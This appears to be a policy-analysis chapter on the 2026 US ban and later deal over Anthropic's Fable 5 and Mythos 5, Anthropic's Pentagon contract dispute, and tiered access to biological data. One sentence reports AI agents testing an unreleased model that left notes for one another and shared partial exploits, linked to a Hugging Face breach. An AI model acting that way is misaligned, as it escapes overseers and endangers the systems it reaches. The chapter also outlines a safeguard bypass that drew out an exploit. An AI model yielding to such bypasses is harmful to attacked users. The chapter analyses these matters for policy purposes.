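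Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access, or at most one in a thousand of those expected to need it.

Admitting more partners would help defenders, but each one is another place from which access could leak. If every partner had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a leak each month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in six months would be about 14% with 50 partners and 45% with 200. A developer might therefore expand slowly even if it had no commercial reason to keep the group small. The added risk is also a reason to give priority to applicants who would fix the most flaws per month of access. A small team that maintains widely used code may do better on that measure than another large company.

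Small countries are at a disadvantage under Anthropic's approach. An attack on the power grid of a country with five million people could cut off everyone there and still affect far fewer than 100 million. Anthropic gave the 100 million figure as an estimate for most partners, not a minimum, and it says it wants to include more countries. But it chose the June group after working with the US government, among others, and most governments had no comparable role. A country without a partner can install the patches that others produce and scan its own systems with a public model or an open-weight one, though attackers can download the open-weight model too.

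## The June 2026 ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the agreement that ended it

Anthropic had largely set its own rules for who could use its strongest models until June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department forbade it to let any foreigner use the two newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. By July 1, the two sides had reached an agreement and both models were available again.

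The same models were therefore available first under the company's own limits, then not at all, and then under limits agreed with the government. No other case comes as close to a direct comparison of a ban and a deal. However, the ban was short, and it was not strictly a ban, because Anthropic could negotiate an end to it.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the ban, President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a gentler approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a threshold that is also secret.

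Officials also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. Under a separate part of the order, officials had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own partner programme, had mostly left out organisations of this kind.

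Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the ban, points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to a model, so a developer and the government could restrict a model to them indefinitely. The same article says the administration first planned on 90 days and shortened the period to win over the industry.

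The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits for releasing a model. But another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on such laws when it wrote to Anthropic.

Even without that threat, developers had reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that companies that stayed out might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. They saw the framework as a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023.

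### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to the models without a licence, and he did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

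The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its Glasswing partners, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if every such finding led to a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

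Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before Congress in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, and that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. He acknowledged that no other agency had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said a private letter to one company didn't need their approval.

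The shutdown affected even the NSA, which had been using the newest Mythos and whose director Trump had just put in charge of judging such models, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing both models. The ban therefore interrupted work that could have shown how strong the safeguards were.

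### How the models came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations (about 100, according to Nextgov) and their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Public, with filters | Approved partners |
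| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Listed organisations |
| From July 1 | Public, with an added filter | Listed organisations, with more to follow after talks with officials |

Mythos returned before Fable, even though it has fewer safeguards. Mythos went only to organisations that the government had approved by name, while anyone could buy Fable, so Fable depended much more on the filters that Amazon had got around.

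The change in the last row outlasted the ban. From June 30 Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to anyone, but it kept consulting the government about which other American and foreign partners should have it. It did the same when it launched Mythos 5.1.

### What Anthropic gave and what Commerce kept

Reuters saw the letter that ended the controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It promised the government:

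- expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the fixes
- dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research and government testing
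- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The main new parts seem to be the extra staff and computing power, wider access to the safeguards, and the duty to report. Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide or set a date for any of these promises.

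Neither side has mentioned a cash payment, whereas Nvidia's H200 chips carry a 25% charge. The computing power is a payment in kind, but it also strengthens the safeguards if government testers use it to find weaknesses in them.

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. In the June 26 letter he had also reserved the right to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". Clearview AI's settlement with the ACLU left it to a judge to decide whether the company had broken its promises, but under this agreement the Commerce Department decides. It could bring back the ban even if Anthropic had kept all its commitments.

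### Whether the ban or the deal reduced the danger

Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. These models included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

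Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

If the tests are right, the ban did almost nothing to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have used another AI model the same evening. In the theoretical model discussed earlier, a ban that prevents none of the harm is worse than open release, because it gives up the benefit and still has to be enforced.

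The better argument for the ban is that if one technique got past Fable 5's filters for a minor task, another might have unlocked the rest of the model's abilities. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who had just heard about the first technique could reasonably have wanted to stop and check.

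The earlier example, in which unrestricted use does 300 of harm a year and the product provides 100 of benefit, gives a rough test of this argument. Nineteen days offline would give up about 5 of benefit and avoid at most 16 of harm. Even a perfect pause would be worthwhile only if the filters had been letting through more than a third of the harm. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would be a thirtieth. The case for the pause therefore depends on how bad the worst attacks could be and how good the filters already were.

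On the second point, Anthropic reports that the government's own testers at CAISI examined Fable's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, in which he cited CAISI when asked who had analysed the risk behind the ban. CAISI may have formed its view only after June 12, or Commerce may have considered even strong safeguards too weak for a model this capable.

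None of this explains why Commerce banned Mythos 5 as well. Its approved users already had a version with some of the cybersecurity safeguards removed, so they had little to gain from Amazon's technique. The ban took the model away from people who were using it to defend software. The other Anthropic models stayed available, presumably including the older Mythos Preview, so the defenders probably still had a model they could use.

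The deal's clearest technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained during the negotiations. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the answers it doesn't block may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new technique.

The improved classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only into its safety margin of probably harmless requests. If other models will do the blocked task, the new classifier prevents little direct harm, but it could still help by forcing attackers to start further from the dangerous abilities.

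Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four things:

1. how much it adds to what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily someone could find it.

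By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two criteria. A shared scale would have made the dispute between the company and the government more specific. But a high score would hurt the companies drafting the scale, and the government would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

### Is remote access an export?

Export controls traditionally apply to things that leave the country, such as a machine, a file or a set of instructions. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, but never received the model's weights.

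Lutnick claimed authority on two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. If there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, a separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

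Mayer Brown finds several weak points in this. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A regulation about the intelligence services of particular countries is also an odd basis for restricting all foreigners.

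Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't have that power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The department's position makes more sense as policy. An intelligence service that wants to break into a network needs the model's answers, wherever the weights are. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department's fears some factual support. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks the difference between exporting a technology and giving access to it will keep eroding. He also notes the irony that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody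 can contain them once they are published. Controls on access would therefore apply only to models whose developers can already refuse a customer or close an account.

A court nearly had to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, used Fable 5 in its products and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on June 23, asking the court to cancel the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*, the company argued that no existing category of export control covers access to a model in the cloud and called the harm to its business "existential".

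Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Just Security's article had predicted that the courts would quickly block any licensing scheme without a basis in statute. But the government did cite a statute, and the deal ended the only reported lawsuit before a judge could rule on whether it was enough. Anthropic took no part in the case and thanked the administration for its partnership. Like Nvidia, which depends on the same department for its licences, Anthropic had little to gain from fighting officials whose goodwill it would need for its next product.

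### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the ban on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with about 20 customers, whom the administration had approved and OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own threshold for cyber risk but acknowledged that unforeseen risks were possible. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

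After a short wait, the administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

No public order required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to confirming this in his July testimony, when a member of Congress asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that refuses to join the voluntary framework can therefore expect a letter like Anthropic's, whether or not a court would uphold it.

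### A rulebook that few people have read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August but decided not to publish it. The executive order had classified the hacking test and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official said the administration had no duty to share a document widely just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the final text to a group of large companies on August 4 but did not let them scan or photograph it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

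People at the meetings have described parts of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. A September Axios article, also titled *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

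The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. That makes sense for models that are already public, but unreleased open-weight models most need review because nobody can withdraw them later. The White House also has no such influence over Chinese developers. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that."

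The timing of the review is another weakness. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to early May, when AI agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial exploits. A review in the 30 days before launch would have come too late to prevent that. Limiting employees' access during the review addresses the same danger, but only for those few weeks. The framework also has no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

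### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics on both the left and right have called this arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that the president now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, a power Congress never gave him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman with a bipartisan AI oversight bill, complained that officials were choosing who gets access company by company, with "No law. No process."

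The Center for American Progress imagines two ways a president could abuse the system. One political party could get a new model before an election while the other had to wait, or officials could delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect because the rules and the list of partners are secret.

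But the threat did get results. Anthropic improved a safeguard in less than three weeks and gave the government written promises about future models, and OpenAI held back a model while officials examined it. Congress had passed no law requiring any of this. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic said on the day of the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

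However, the results are modest, and most did not depend on secrecy. The government has a good reason to hide the exact threshold, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model to score just below it. It has no similar reason to hide the rest, because it would not help an attacker to know, for example, who decides, how long the decision may take, what a company can do if it disagrees or how partners are chosen.

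A threat can be effective even if it is limited. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted on June 12, but it would have had to give its reasons, and Anthropic could have shown a judge within days that eight other models could write the same exploit. The ban might then have been shorter, or left Mythos alone. When a Republican congressman raised the subject of new rules, Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

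Just Security's article argues that the largest companies may prefer the present system because they have access to the White House and can use its approval to keep competitors out. June's events support this only in part, since Anthropic lost weeks of sales and OpenAI had to postpone its launch. The disadvantage to smaller developers is clearer. Most were not at the August meeting, and some that publish their model weights fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval. If that happens, the approved companies will profit from the reduced competition, whether or not the review makes anyone safer.

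Foreign customers have no part in these negotiations and could lose access again without warning. Some European politicians called the June order a "kill switch" and urged the European Union to reduce its dependence on American AI. To avoid a repeat, a bank in Frankfurt could move some of its work to an open-weight model that it runs itself. Anthropic's filters and the Commerce Department's letters would not apply to that work.

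## Use limits a customer will not accept: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Four months before the Commerce Department's export-control order, Anthropic was trying to limit how one of its customers, the Defense Department, could use Claude. It wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that kill without a person making the decision. The department refused, declared Anthropic a security risk and moved most of its classified AI work to Anthropic's rivals.

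### How a usage limit binds a customer

A customer that uses a model for a forbidden purpose breaches its contract, and the supplier can then suspend the service, end the agreement or sue. A lawsuit would achieve little here, because damages usually cover the supplier's own losses, and Anthropic would lose hardly any money if an agency used Claude to watch Americans. The people under surveillance would be harmed, but they have no contract to enforce. That leaves suspension and termination, which work only if the supplier finds out about the breach and can switch the model off.

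Anthropic gave special versions of its models, called Claude Gov, to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After the handover, Anthropic could not read requests on the Pentagon's networks, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. The government did not dispute any of this.

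A supplier may know little about how a customer uses its tools. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Even if the military had used them, that might not have broken either limit, because officers can use AI to help choose a target and still make the decision themselves.

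Anthropic could still withhold its next model. Claude doesn't update itself once installed, so a customer that loses its supplier is left with an ageing version. But withholding the next model is a serious threat only if the customer can't buy an equally good one elsewhere.

The terms may have had some effect anyway. A large agency employs lawyers and auditors who read contracts, and many officials would hesitate to order something that a contract forbids. The department was determined to remove the two limits, which suggests that it expected them to matter, unless it objected mainly on principle.

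### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025, the department's digital and AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The department was already using Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to do some work that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, but had always excluded the two disputed uses. Officials had not treated those exclusions as a danger, and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

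That autumn the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts.

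Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

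Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

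In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later said he was referring to an executive's remark to a software contractor. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that can't see how its customer uses its product has to ask someone, and in this case Michael cited the question as part of the evidence against Anthropic.

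### Two laws and two rulings

The government had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and relied instead on its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

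The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it had refused to pause the designation, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in wartime purchasing. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic could do that while training a new model, without access to the old one.

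The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

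A win for Anthropic would not restore the two limits, because a court can stop the government from punishing a seller that refuses its terms but won't make the government accept the seller's terms. Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI signed an agreement covering the department's classified networks. It announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The table compares Anthropic's terms with the account in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), as amended on March 2.

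| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Supplier's control after installation | None | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |

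The weapons clause adds little to existing law. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so its limits would remain even if those were later loosened. The published wording partly supports this, since it cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the phrase about human control has no date.

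The surveillance clause is stronger. It covers deliberate tracking of Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). American agencies have bought data from brokers that they might have needed a warrant to collect themselves, so the clause probably forbids something the law allows. But it applies only to intentional surveillance. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that this qualification was worryingly unclear. An agency could say, for example, that it was watching foreigners and picked up Americans' messages by accident.

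OpenAI's technical controls matter more than either clause. The company says it provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved, so it can check for itself whether the department crosses a red line. Anthropic had nothing like this on classified networks. OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power a fully autonomous weapon because the weapon would need the model on board. That seems too confident, since a drone with a working data link could take instructions from a distant server. A filter may also be unable to tell whether the person named in a request is American, or whether an officer has approved a strike.

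Outsiders can't check how much control OpenAI has. The government released the February 27 amendment with its "System Oversight" section entirely blacked out. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on another contract document, which called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and it rejected the wording. The department agrees, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as the signed version.

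If the filters work as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has more power to interfere with a running military system than Anthropic ever had. The department accepted this from OpenAI while calling Anthropic a sabotage risk. If its reason is that it trusts OpenAI and not Anthropic, the designation depends more on its opinion of the supplier than on the technology.

### Who should decide what the military may do

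The department argues that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and that they did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to grant an exception.

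Writing for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. Some opponents of military AI share part of the concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told the Intercept she worried that private corporations were making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

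Anthropic answered that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It did not compare either limit to a veto, and Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from. The weapons limit was like a manufacturer's warning that a product isn't fit for some purpose. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way because it rests partly on a political judgement about what a government should be able to learn about its citizens.

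Supporters of that limit doubt that requiring uses to be "lawful" is a sufficient safeguard. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, pointed out that Congress wrote existing surveillance law long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. In *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, the law professor Dorf argues that both disputed uses may already be illegal but that Anthropic had good reasons to want explicit terms. If he is right about the law, the department would have given up little by agreeing.

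The democratic argument is persuasive against a company that wants to approve operations as they happen. It is weaker against terms fixed in advance, because elected officials can read the terms and buy from someone else. It also isn't a reason why a company that declines a sale should lose its other customers.

### Why one seller could not hold the line

The department needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms. If each supplier had a 90% chance of refusing on principle, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 66% with four suppliers (0.9⁴) and 43% with eight (0.9⁸). The real chance is probably lower, since each supplier knows that its refusal will achieve nothing if a rival accepts.

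Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil and removed some of their models' restrictions, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI also accepted the clause, but supplied ChatGPT with its standard safeguards. On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies for classified work. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about their terms.

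Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind, and it gives each supplier less power to insist on a limit.

Anthropic could probably afford to lose the sale. The 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. But Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*,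 a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that other developers all saw the consequences of defying a customer that also writes the rules. A developer that might have given up one contract to keep a use limit now has to consider whether it can afford to lose every customer that works for the military.

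Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days, while the dispute was in the news, and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic's two limits no longer apply to work that has moved to other models. Any protection there has to come from the law, the department's own rules or the new suppliers' terms.

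A seller has a stronger position when the buyer can't find a substitute. In April, while the supply-chain dispute was in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it. The seller keeps this advantage only until a rival catches up. Developers could try to refuse together, but competitors who agree on terms of sale might break antitrust law.

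Congress could impose the same limits on every supplier, so that the department could not escape them by switching. This would also meet the department's main objection, because elected officials would be setting the rules. Before the deadline passed, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called for Congress to step in (*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). The administration has taken the opposite approach. Tillipman reports that a presidential memorandum in June directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, even if they are only subcontractors.

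## Tiered access to biological data and design tools

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold similar models, but a developer who needs a particular set of laboratory measurements may have only one place to get them. Whoever holds the data therefore has more power to set terms. In early 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers and lawyers proposed limits on access to new data about dangerous viruses. Around the same time, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, published a plan for limiting access to the AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and genomes.

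### Why draw the boundary at the data

A biological AI model learns from biological data roughly as a chatbot learns from text. To train a protein language model, for example, developers write millions of proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, then hide some letters and train the model to fill them in. The trained model can help predict what a change to a protein will do. Vaccine designers need such predictions, but the same predictions could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

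Few developers of biological AI models keep them on their own computers the way Anthropic keeps Mythos. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards. More than half of those with safeguards were general-purpose models such as Claude. Biological models also need relatively little computing. The largest training runs that Epoch AI could estimate took about 10²⁴ operations, which is the cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The treaty would therefore forbid almost none of these models.

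Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the supply of good data than on computing. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, likewise describes data as the leading indicator of new abilities, and notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Learning what a virus's mutations do requires experiments, which take a laboratory, skilled staff and money. Many of the most sensitive datasets therefore don't exist yet, so a rule could apply to them before anyone publishes them.

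### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In 2025, at an anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a proposal in *Science* the following February. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), released the same month, describes the controls in more detail. It sorts data into five levels by how much the data might help an AI model learn abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

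| Level | Data, in general terms | Condition of access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | Data on how viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics spread and survive | Accredited identity | As above, plus security keys and watermarks |
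| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and respond to treatment | Approval of the intended use | As above, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance | As above, with stricter identity checks and records |

The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so level 3 data doesn't have to come from a level 3 laboratory.

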